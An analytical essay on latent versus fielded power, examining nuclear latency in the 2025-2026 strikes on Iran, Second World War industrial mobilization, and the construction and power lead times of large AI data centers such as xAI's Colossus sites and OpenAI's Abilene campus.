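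Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders on June 13, 2025. The United States also bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and tunnels at Isfahan. The strikes set the program back significantly, but the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

Israel and the United States launched a larger attack on February 28, 2026, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and other senior officials, according to the NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*. The nuclear program was only part of the reason for the attack; Brewer describes the aims as toppling the government and destroying Iran's conventional forces. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* recounts that huge protests in January had also persuaded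 many people in Washington and Tel Aviv that the Islamic Republic was close to collapse.

Iran's government survived, hit back at American bases and energy facilities in the Gulf, and used its control of the Strait of Hormuz. The think tank Defense Priorities argues that the war turned Iran's latent power over the strait into lasting leverage. If so, Iran's most useful latent capacity was its position beside a shipping lane, which it could exploit without spending months building a weapon. The United States and Iran later reached a memorandum of understanding to end the conflict.

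### Whether Iran refutes the theory

Brewer concludes that Iran's program was advanced enough to alarm its enemies and vulnerable enough to tempt them to attack. He also thinks that Iran, on balance, met all of Fuhrmann's conditions, so it should have deterred an attack. It could produce bomb material and its stakes were obviously high. As for restraint, American and Israeli intelligence agencies believed that Khamenei had not yet approved a bomb.

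Fuhrmann had disagreed about restraint in an April 2025 article, two months before the first strikes. He judged that Iran was well placed technically but failed on reassurance, since some American and Israeli officials believed it was bent on building weapons. He expected this to rule out deterrence by proliferation and add to the calls for preventive attack, and that forecast holds up well. He also suggested that Iran could still deter by delayed attack or doubt if it convinced attackers that its program would survive, which "may be easier to do than it seems". This suggestion holds up less well, because much of the uranium did survive but the prospect of its survival had not prevented the attacks.

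The two scholars reach different verdicts largely because "restraint" can mean two things. Iran's program was probably restrained under Fuhrmann's written definition, which depends on a decision by the leadership, but probably not under the standard that matters in his theory, which is what rivals believe. Brewer concedes that when a country is so close to a bomb, the difference between having an option and having a weapons program may mean little to the governments that feel threatened.

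The theory becomes circular if every attack on a latent state counts as proof that the state failed to reassure its rivals, because then no attack can count against it. Fuhrmann avoids this problem for Iran because he made his judgment beforehand. Applying the theory to another country would likewise require estimating what its rivals believe before they act. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed. That is plausible, though their alliances would make an attack on them risky even if they had no nuclear plants.

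One case can't show how much latency contributed to Iran's defeat. Between 2023 and 2025 Iran's nuclear program advanced, but Iran also lost its strongest ally and many of its air defenses, Israel became more willing to take risks, and American policy changed. Brewer finds that greater nuclear capability coincided with less security, and he convincingly explains how the program helped cause the attack. But nobody knows whether Israel would have attacked an Iran that had only missiles and militias. Successful deterrence is also harder to see than failure, because an attack that a government never seriously planned leaves little evidence.

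Iran is a single case, but one failure can refute a sweeping claim that nuclear latency deters attack. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2004 that a smart country only needs to develop the capability to make a bomb, and called this "the best deterrence". Iran's enemies attacked it even though it was within weeks of having the material for a bomb.

Some commentators go further and conclude that only finished weapons protect a country. The Diplomatic Insight's *The Iran War Has Broken Nuclear Deterrence Theory* contrasts Iran with North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006 and has not been attacked since. The comparison leaves out countries that tried to build a bomb and were stopped, such as Iraq. North Korea may also have benefited before its first test from uncertainty about whether it had a bomb. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated a 50-50 chance that North Korea already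 had one or two weapons, and Fuhrmann thinks this possibility may have influenced some American officials during the 1994 crisis.

Unbuilt weapons seem to have some deterrent value, but how much depends on what the rival is planning. Iran's latency probably helped to delay a diplomatic censure. Fuhrmann said in his talk that latency helps against a quick invasion or an attempt to overthrow the government only if the state is very close to a bomb, probably within days. Iran was not close enough, because it was weeks from having the uranium for a bomb and would have needed more time to turn that uranium into a weapon.

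### Iran's remaining capacity

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms as of June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. In September 2026 the agency reported that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

The IAEA knows even less about a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit and they have still not seen the plant. In November 2026 the agency reported that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). That month the United States, Britain,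 France and Germany demanded that Iran let the inspectors back in, as Israel National News reported in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

Iran's conversion time is probably longer than it was before the attacks, because it has lost its main enrichment plants and some of its scientists. But outsiders can no longer estimate it with much confidence. If Iran can still reach the uranium and has a working plant somewhere, it could be fairly short. That uncertainty might give Iran some deterrence, or it might lead Israel to strike again.

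## Industrial mobilization in the Second World War

Israel and the United States attacked Iran before it had turned its uranium into a weapon, so its case shows little about what a state gains by converting all its resources into military power. The Second World War is the fullest test of that. Six great powers turned their economies toward war between 1939 and 1945, and historians have estimated how large each economy was, how much of it went to the military and how many weapons it produced. The richer side won, but Germany and Japan won almost everywhere for the first two or three years, which is hard to explain if economic size alone decides wars.

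### The economic balance

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compared the great powers by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. In 1938 the countries that would be fighting as Allies by 1942 had an advantage of about 2.4 to 1 over Germany, Italy and Japan. It shrank to 2 to 1 in 1941, by which time Germany was using the French economy and invading the Soviet one, and then grew to about 3.1 to 1 in 1944. (Harrison's text gives 3.3 to 1 for 1944, but he later corrected a spreadsheet error in the Soviet figures.)

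These ratios count the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies from the start, although neither was fighting Germany until 1941. In 1938 Britain and France had a combined GDP of $470 billion in 1990 prices, against $686 billion for Germany (with Austria), Italy and Japan. With empires and smaller allies included, the Allies led by 1.4 to 1. But more than a quarter of the Allied total came from British colonies such as India, where output per person was about a tenth of the British level and people consumed most of what they produced. The Allies gained their large advantage only because Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States.

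A state's annual war effort depends on the size of its economy and on how much of it the government can redirect:

war spending = GDP × share mobilized

The table applies this to 1942, using Harrison's figures for GDP and for the share of national income that went to the military. The last column is a separate estimate of each country's combat munitions output, at 1944 US prices. Raymond Goldsmith, a former official of the US War Production Board, published the estimate in 1946, and *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reproduces it.

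| Country | GDP in 1942 ($ billion, 1990 prices) | Share mobilized | War spending ($ billion, 1990 prices) | Munitions made ($ billion, 1944 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,235 | 32% | 395 | 20 |
| Britain | 353 | 52% | 184 | 9 |
| Soviet Union | 274 | 61% | 167 | 11.5 |
| Germany | 417 | 63% | 263 | 8.5 |
| Japan | 197 | 33% | 65 | 3 |
| Italy | 145 | 22% | 32 | no estimate |

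In the year compared, the Soviet Union apparently spent over a third less on the war than Germany but made over a third more munitions. The comparison is rough because the figures use different prices. One reason for the gap is that the Soviet Union paid its conscripts very little. It spent 2.6 times as much on munitions as on military pay, while Germany spent slightly less on munitions than on pay.

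The Soviet lead in tank production is also less puzzling with these figures than with Mearsheimer's, because Germany's GDP in 1942 was only about one and a half times the Soviet Union's.

The share of an economy mobilized for war matters most when two economies are close in size, as the German and Soviet ones were. Harrison argues that Germany would have won in the east if it had mobilized 60 percent and the Soviet Union only 30. Elsewhere the share made little difference. Japan mobilized 76 percent in 1944, or about $144 billion. The United States mobilized 45 percent that year and spent nearly five times as much.

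### Ready forces first, economic size later

Harrison divides the war into two periods. In the first, which lasted until about the end of 1941 or early 1942, economic size mattered less than the forces each side already had and how well it used them. Germany had the most forces. Between 1935 and 1939 it made as many munitions as Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States combined, and its strategy was to defeat each opponent before that opponent could mobilize. Germany and Japan also had the advantage of surprise and generally better troops. Harrison quotes the historian Richard Overy: "no rational man in early 1942 would have guessed at the eventual ...".

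Harrison attributes the end of the war's first period, when Germany and Japan were winning, largely to their military failures rather than to their running out of resources. He treats the Battle of Moscow in 1941 as the point where economic factors began to matter.

In the second period the two sides wore each other down, and the Allies could replace their losses more easily. Between 1942 and 1944 they made 184,200 tanks and self-propelled guns, against 39,600 for Germany, Italy and Japan. They also made 299,500 combat aircraft against 114,600. The annual figures for combat aircraft, in thousands, are as follows:

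| Country | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 1.4 (December) | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Britain | 8.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| Soviet Union | – | 8.2 (second half) | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Japan | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 21.0 |
| Italy | 3.3 (second half) | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 (to August) | – |

Harrison counts only the months when a country was at war, so the American and Soviet rows start in 1941. American factories were already making munitions before then. Goldsmith estimates that they made $1.5 billion worth in 1940, $4.5 billion in 1941 and $42 billion in 1944.

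Germany tripled its aircraft production between 1942 and 1944, while it was losing the war. It had relied on small firms and skilled craftsmen who kept improving their products, which kept costs high and quantities low. It began to switch to mass production only in 1942 and 1943. By 1944 the three main Allies were making 130,000 combat aircraft a year, against 55,000 for Germany and Japan. A shortage of imports limited Japan's production. The Allied blockade cut off coal, oil and other materials, and the economy collapsed soon after the war effort peaked.

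### How long American conversion took

In 1940 the United States had enormous latent power but very little fielded capability. *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025) recounts that the country made almost a third of the world's manufactured goods between 1936 and 1938, even though the Depression had left many of its factories idle. Yet in May 1940 the Army's entire stock of larger bombs consisted of just under 12,000 weighing 500 pounds and around 4,300 weighing 1,000 pounds.

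American industrial mobilization began with foreign orders. In 1938 Britain and France bought five times as many American aircraft as the US government did, and they were willing to pay for new engine factories. In November 1939 Congress let countries at war buy American arms if they paid cash and shipped the goods themselves. But American companies needed about two years to fill the orders, and France had received only a fraction of the aircraft it had ordered when Germany invaded in May 1940.

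The invasion also led the United States to increase military spending. In June 1940 the Army adopted a $6 billion munitions program to equip 1.2 million men and build factories that could equip four million. Commercial factories could not easily make explosives or fill shells, so the government paid for new plants and hired private companies, including Quaker Oats and Procter and Gamble, to run them. Builders had started on 22 plants by the end of the year. A shell-loading plant took nine months on average. By the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the War Department had finished 57 percent of its new plant construction.

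Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942, and builders finished most of the munitions plants that summer. Deliveries of most munitions peaked in late 1943 and 1944.

Prewar planners expected mobilization to take 18 months. It peaked almost three and a half years after the June 1940 program and about two years after Pearl Harbor, partly because the government kept raising its goals. The starting date is also debatable, because President Roosevelt mobilized in stages. The War Department's plans had assumed a single mobilization day on which a powerful new agency would start directing the economy, but Roosevelt thought this was politically impossible in peacetime and did not want to give up so much authority.

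The Army could have had more weapons sooner by getting the most out of its existing plants. Instead, the government put over $14 billion into new factories between 1940 and 1942, which competed with current production for money and materials. Hacker describes this as an implicit choice of military strategy, because it meant that American forces would not have the weapons to fight at full capacity until late 1943. One senator complained in 1940 that the Army wanted 18 to 24 months to get ready when wars were "being settled in 30 days". France did fall almost that quickly, but the United States had time to prepare because it had an ocean on either side.

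### Cars, bombers and tanks

American carmakers had more experience with mass production than anyone else. In 1938 they built 2.5 million passenger cars, a million more than the rest of the world combined. But they were slow to convert to war production, which Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, blames on weak government authority, missing plants and tools, and constant changes to military designs.

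In 1940, the first agency in charge of production could ask companies to convert to military production but couldn't require it. Car sales were recovering from the Depression, and car companies expected little postwar use for the tools and factories that military work required. Only 8 percent of the car industry's workers had moved to defense production in 1940, and car production used up steel, nickel and rubber that the military needed.

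William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, ran the agency that took over in January 1941. That April he persuaded carmakers to cut production by about 20 percent starting in August, but the cut was measured against a record year, so they gave up little. A rival agency then announced a 50 percent cut without consulting him, and after much argument the two agencies settled on 43 percent. The much more powerful War Production Board replaced Knudsen's agency in January 1942. At its first meeting it ordered companies to stop making cars once they had met their January quotas. By July about 95 percent of the industry was working on defense.

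The car industry's conversion appears to have taken six months, but much of the work had begun earlier. As of October 1941, the companies planned to do 62 percent of their defense work in new factories paid for by the government. Estimates of how much existing car plant could be converted ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the companies at the low end. The companies became more optimistic after the government stopped them from making cars. An outsider measuring latent power would have had the same difficulty, because the people who knew most about the factories had a reason to understate what the factories could do.

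Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, were a bottleneck in the production of nearly every weapon. About 200 small firms, with fewer than 100 employees each on average, made most of them. These firms were afraid to expand because the orders might disappear. Deliveries took six to twelve months, and some manufacturers made the shortage worse by hoarding tools they weren't using. The government eventually bought tools in advance and kept a pool of spares for contractors.

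**Willow Run.** Ford built B-24 bombers at Willow Run, near Detroit, using the methods of a car assembly line. Those methods work best when a design stays the same, but the B-24's kept changing. Wanek reports that 372 modifications to the original design took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Changes to the nose turret in 1943 took another 262,000 hours. The total of 600,000 hours is about 300 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

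Ford's solution was to build the bombers in blocks. It finished a set number of aircraft to the old design while it prepared the line for the new one, and then switched. This kept production going, but it meant knowingly building outdated aircraft. A count of bombers therefore somewhat overstates the useful capability the factory produced.

The Army built only 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935, all by hand and all different. By 1940 it had 28 ready for combat. It first turned to locomotive companies, but Knudsen thought they were used to making a few specialized machines at a time, so he asked Chrysler to mass-produce the tanks. Chrysler's existing factories had the wrong layout, so the government paid for a new one, the Detroit Tank Arsenal.

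Construction of Chrysler's tank arsenal began in September 1940 and finished the following April. Equipping it took longer, because Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures for its first tank, the M3, and the Navy and the Army's air forces had priority for tools. Soon after production started, the Army declared the M3 obsolete and replaced it with the M4 Sherman. The arsenal was fully operational in early 1942. American factories made 331 tanks in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943.

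Materials were short in 1942, partly because the government had waited so long to restrict car production. Engineers redesigned many tank parts to use less nickel and other alloys, without much harm to the armor. But tanks still needed tracks, and according to Wanek, more than 10,000 tanks were behind schedule in November 1942 because there wasn't enough steel track.

By 1943 the tank plants could make 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000 because the Army no longer wanted so many. Four of the sixteen plants closed by the end of the year. Over about three years, the limit on production had moved from factories and tools to materials and then to demand, so a correct assessment of the bottleneck in 1940 would have been out of date by 1943.

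### France, China and the Soviet Union

France and Britain together had a larger economy than Germany in 1938, and France had almost five million men in its army after mobilizing in September 1939, when Germany had about 4.5 million. Germany still defeated France in about six weeks in 1940. France's colonies, its unfilled aircraft orders and whatever its factories might have made by 1942 did not prevent this defeat.

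German occupation authorities extracted 30 to 40 percent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union partly to obtain food and industrial materials, but it got as much food from France as from all the Soviet territory it occupied, and more industrial materials. An enemy can capture a rich country's latent power, so it is dangerous for a country to have such power without enough forces to defend it.

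China failed in a different way. Its GDP in 1938 was 1.4 times that of the whole Japanese empire and nearly twice that of Japan itself. But its output per person was only a third of Japan's, and its economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937. China survived mainly because it was too big for Japan to occupy entirely.

*Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) explains why large, poor economies tended to break down, drawing mostly on the First World War. The army took young men and horses from the farms. Factories switched to weapons and uniforms, so they had little cloth or metalware to sell to farmers. Farmers who could buy nothing with their money kept their food, and prices in the cities soared. Governments then often tried to buy food at low fixed prices, which gave farmers even less reason to sell. The cities could starve while the country had enough food overall. Britain imported much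 of its food and looked more vulnerable, but it could pay its farmers more, and they grew more.

Total GDP therefore exaggerated the mobilizable wealth, in Mearsheimer's term, of countries like China.

The Soviet Union survived 1942, although by this logic it should have collapsed. It was slightly poorer per person than Japan, and its GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942 as Germany overran its territory. Yet in those two years it raised the military share of its output from 17 to 61 percent, a larger shift than any other great power made over a similar period, and more than doubled its munitions production.

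Harrison attributes Soviet mobilization partly to Stalin's collective farms, which kept peasants from withholding food as they had in the First World War. The state fed soldiers and war workers first and left the peasants with what remained. The country's size, Allied aid and the evacuation of factories from the German advance also helped. In the 1930s the government had spread military orders through civilian industry, at the expense of consumers, so many factories were ready to convert when Germany attacked. Because part of the conversion was already done, Soviet speed in 1941 and 1942 is a poor guide to how fast an unprepared country could convert.

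### Whether economics decided the war

Harrison concludes that economics ultimately determined the outcome in the second period. One objection is that counts of tanks and soldiers leave out morale. He replies that armies in the two world wars rarely lost the will to fight, and that defeat usually made commanders and soldiers try harder. Another objection is that good strategy was needed to use the equipment well. He answers that the richer side could survive bad strategy, while Germany could not absorb a disaster like Stalingrad.

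Both replies are convincing for a long war but much less so for France in 1940. Harrison himself lists the French army of that year among the few armies whose morale failed, and France had no time to recover.

Air and sea power are harder to separate from economics. The Allies could build more ships and aircraft because they had more factories, but control of the sea also determined which economies could keep working. Allied navies confined Germany and Italy to overland trade with their neighbors, while Britain kept importing food and fuel from across the world. Japan's GDP hardly fell between 1942 and 1944, so no one could have told from GDP alone how close the country was to running out of imported materials. Historians who credit the blockade and those who credit American shipyards may be describing two parts of the same process.

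Harrison also has statistical evidence, but it isn't decisive. Across 20 country observations from the two world wars, prewar GDP per person and which war it was together explain about three fifths of the variation in how much output grew or shrank. But the richest countries, such as the United States and Australia, were also the farthest from the fighting. When Harrison controls for distance, income no longer has a statistically significant effect. The data therefore can't show whether these economies grew because they were rich or because they weren't being bombed or invaded.

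A second calculation covers how quickly 14 countries shifted spending to war. Prewar income, distance and the command economy together account for about 80 percent of the variation, compared with 43 percent when Harrison leaves out the command economy. But that variable applies to only one case, the Soviet Union in the Second World War, so it would fit the Soviet result equally well if the real cause were fear of Germany or earlier preparation.

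A more serious problem for the economic explanation is that the Allies' advantage in GDP depended on which countries joined them, and Germany and Japan brought in the largest economies by their own decisions. The advantage also depended on Britain fighting on after France fell and on the Soviet army holding Moscow. Harrison accepts much of this. He writes that economics would not have played an important role if the aggressors' plans for a short war had worked. He therefore claims only that the larger economies were likely to win if the war lasted, and their size did not guarantee that it would.

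He also confines the argument to 1914 to 1945. Before then, most economies had too many farm workers to support total war. Afterward, nuclear weapons allowed a small rich country or a large poor one to acquire devastating force for a few billion dollars.

### Time bought by distance and allies

In the Second World War, latent power mattered only for states that survived long enough to convert it into fielded forces. The time a state had depended on its geography and on who else was fighting. The United States began expanding its munitions industry eighteen months before it entered the war, and its factories were mostly safe from attack afterward. Britain and the Soviet Union had neither advantage, but by staying in the war they gave American industry time to reach full production.

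American industry eventually made about two thirds of the weapons the Allies used. Sharing them with Britain and the Soviet Union slowed the equipping of American forces. The delay was probably justified, because an ally already at the front could use the weapons at once, while much of the American army was still in training.

In the First World War, the United States also had great industrial capacity but much less time to mobilize it. It entered the war in April 1917, and its war production would have peaked in 1919 or 1920, but the war ended in November 1918. American companies had supplied the Allies with explosives and raw materials, but American troops in Europe fought largely with British and French weapons.

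## Building and powering an AI data center

A one-gigawatt AI data center usually takes longer to build than the nine months American builders averaged for a shell-loading plant in 1941. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for large American sites to reach one gigawatt after construction starts. The one-year figure was a projection by Elon Musk's company xAI, which missed it by about four months. Connecting a site to the grid can take even longer.

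### The steps and their order

A developer first needs land and a promise of electricity. The local utility studies whether the grid can carry the load, plans new lines, orders transformers, builds a substation and gets regulators' approval. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that this process now averages four years in the United States, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years.

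The developer also applies for building, water and air-quality permits. Even a site on grid power usually needs an air permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run. According to Epoch AI, the plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238 of these generators.

Crews then clear the land and put up the shell, which takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets. Contractors also install the cooling system. Liquid flowing through metal plates attached to the chips absorbs their heat and passes it to water. Equipment outside removes the heat by evaporating some of the water or by blowing air over refrigerated coils.

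The chips go in last. Technicians install the racks, connect the network and test everything under load (commissioning). At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and the first building was fully running about three months later with some 50,000 Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

The shell, fit-out and commissioning have to be done in sequence, but the developer can apply for permits and power and order transformers and chips in the first week. A large campus also opens in stages, so chips can be running in the first building while crews are still roofing the last. If the site depends on a new grid connection, the connection will normally set the finish date, because it takes four years, about twice as long as the shell. Large transformers have the next longest wait, at two to four years. Lovely advises contractors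 to get a signed power commitment before detailed design, since otherwise the owner may end up with a finished building that has no power.

### Timing construction from outside

Companies rarely publish full schedules, so Epoch AI reconstructs them from satellite images, permits and company statements. It records when land clearing or other construction starts, when the site first operates, and when its total power capacity reaches one gigawatt. Without better evidence, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment is missing.

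That gigawatt is facility power, which covers cooling and lighting as well as the computing equipment. Epoch AI calls the computing equipment's share IT power. Its *Methodology* assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times elsewhere, so a one-gigawatt site has roughly 710 to 830 megawatts for computing.

Epoch AI often estimates IT power by counting the fans on the cooling equipment. It thinks about 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It once got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. Its dates can also be wrong. Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, the capacity of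 only two buildings, and Epoch now dates the next two to May.

### Fast sites and slow sites

The table gives Epoch's estimates for seven American sites. The last two columns compare the month in which Epoch, as of November 2025, expected each site to reach one gigawatt of facility power with what happened. The outcomes are calculated from Epoch's later IT power figures.

| Site | Work began | First operation | Months | IT power, late November 2026 (MW) | 1 GW expected | 1 GW reached |
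|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 | 340 | – | – |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 1,246 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 824 | July 2026 | About November 2026 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 1,037 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | 636 | March 2026 | Not reached |
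| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | 369 | – | – |
| Prometheus (Meta) | April 2022 | October 2025 | 42 | 676 | May 2026 | Not reached |

xAI finished Colossus 1 quickly in part because it bought a former Electrolux factory in Memphis instead of putting up a building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were running there on September 2, 2024, a little over four months after visible work began. The usual figure of 122 days for the build leaves out the time before construction. A company bought the property in December 2023, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, so the chips were running about nine months after the purchase.

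Colossus 2 is a better guide to what a fast builder can do at large scale. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records that xAI started clearing land in late February 2025. By early September it had installed 121 chillers, enough to cool 200 megawatts, but several gas turbines were not fully connected. They appeared to be connected in October, when the first cluster came online, so power was probably among the last things ready. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that rival sites took around 15 months to reach the same size, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

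The slower sites are harder to interpret. Work at Prometheus began months before ChatGPT came out, so its 42 months probably include a change of plan. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* notes that the first building looked ready before its official start, but that Microsoft's design pairs it with a second building.

### Which dates held

None of the five sites reached one gigawatt in the month Epoch AI had expected. Amazon's site came closest, at about two months late, according to Epoch's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Colossus 2 and Abilene were about four months late, though the date for Abilene's last two buildings is an estimate because Oracle gave none. Fairwater Atlanta seems to have finished its four tracked buildings below one gigawatt, so that forecast was wrong about size as well as timing. Epoch's forecasts drew on company plans but were not company promises.

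Musk's own dates were much less accurate. He announced on January 17, 2026 that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch estimates its IT power at 239 megawatts for January and 490 for April.

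Microsoft opened the first building at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in April 2026, a month later than Epoch AI had expected. The expected completion date for the whole site has moved from September 2027 to May 2028, but Microsoft has also redesigned it, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

Less prominent projects probably do worse. Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reported that developers planned to complete 140 data centers with 16 gigawatts of demand in 2026, and that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the projects to be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction in February. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that capacity could not have opened by December without unusual speed. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics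 group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reported that a satellite analysis by the firm SynMax also found about 40 percent of sites due in 2026 at risk of delay, although the companies denied it.

An analyst who counts announced gigawatts will overestimate a country's data center capacity. Even so, a record of nearly six gigawatts opened worldwide in 2025, and Sightline expected 2026 to beat it.

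### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. Its 2025 estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, a narrower measure that leaves out some of the other computing equipment. Epoch's conversion factor of 1.14 makes that about $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the cost has hardly changed. The current cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

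The split explains why developers will pay a lot to avoid a delay. If the $26 billion of computing hardware loses its value evenly over five years, each month it sits in an unpowered building wastes about $430 million. By comparison, xAI's first substation at Colossus 1 cost $24 million.

### Four months to build, four years to connect

Both figures can be true because the fastest builders switched on their chips before they had a new grid connection. At Colossus 1, the old factory already had 8 megawatts of service, which the city utility agreed to raise to 50 and later 150. xAI built the substation itself in 97 days and brought in 35 gas turbines. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power producer, approved the 150 megawatts only in November 2024, two months after the 100,000 chips were running.

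Abilene also had a head start, because a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, could power its first two buildings while crews worked on a much larger substation. Colossus 2 went further in avoiding the grid. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes three Colossus buildings, two of which run entirely on a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant that xAI built across the state line in Mississippi.

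Utilities also measure the wait from the developer's request for power, while Epoch measures from the start of land clearing. New Carlisle relies on the grid and still opened 16 months after land clearing began, presumably because Amazon had arranged the power beforehand. Epoch also leaves out planned sites that have not started construction, while a utility's queue includes many projects that never will. Applications from large users in Texas came to about 410 gigawatts in April 2026, roughly five times the grid's generating capacity.

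Some developers could get power sooner by agreeing to use less of it at peak times. Epoch describes arrangements in which a data center cuts its load for 1 to 5 percent of the year in exchange for power that would otherwise be unavailable. That seems a small sacrifice for connecting a year or two earlier.

### What on-site power costs

Data centers that generate their own power can avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they have to wait for turbines. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, lists about 1,140 megawatts of turbines that the rental company Solaris has committed to xAI. These make up 67 percent of Solaris's order book, so other customers are competing for the rest. xAI has also ordered 1,900 megawatts of larger turbines from Doosan. At least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the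 largest new proposals are fully off the grid.

Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio shows that on-site power can be the slow step too. Meta put many of its chips in weatherproof tents, which are quick to build. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, twelve tents in the northern part of the site looked complete in August 2026 but still needed gas plants to power them. Epoch expects six to start operating by the end of November and the other six only in mid-2028, when their plant is due.

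Fuel matters less than delay. A one-gigawatt plant running all year produces 8.76 million megawatt-hours. If each megawatt-hour takes 9 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas, at an assumed price of $4 per million Btu, fuel costs about $315 million a year. That is less than the cost of leaving the chips idle for one month in the earlier example. On-site plants make a site more expensive to build, but the extra expense is probably worth it for a developer in a hurry.

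Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. According to Epoch, Colossus 1 received a gas turbine permit in July 2025, almost a year after the first turbines were on site, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed against it. Epoch also suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi for the second site's turbines to get faster approval. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centers. Sightline counted more than ten new moratorium proposals in American states in a single month, many in places where people blame data centers for rising power prices.

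A government can override some of these obstacles by putting one site at the front of the grid queue or waiving an air permit, much as Washington gave the Navy priority for machine tools in 1941. But other projects would then wait longer for a grid connection, and neither measure would speed up turbine production.

### Whether longer lead times slow the growth of compute

In a newsletter article, Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would soon slow because each larger step takes longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. Hundreds of thousands of chips require a new data center, which takes one to two years to build, and a gigawatt site takes longer. The largest increases require new chip factories, which take longer to build than any data center. Epoch estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about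 a year to the lead time.

Lead times slow growth only if investors wait for results. Epoch expected them to wait, because they would want to see whether the last ten billion dollars paid off before spending hundreds of billions. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch estimated that the longer lead times would delay this to 2035.

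Epoch listed several objections to its own argument. Investors might learn to judge returns before a system goes into service, for example from better benchmarks. Enough political will and money could shorten construction. The effect might be smaller than a year, perhaps only four months per tenfold increase. A company could also keep scaling its training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips.

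The record since then supports the claim about construction times. Colossus 1 took a little over four months to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 took between 15 and 16 months to reach 1.1 million. Colossus 2 therefore took about eleven months longer to reach eleven times the compute, which is close to Epoch's rule. However, two sites from one unusually fast company are weak evidence.

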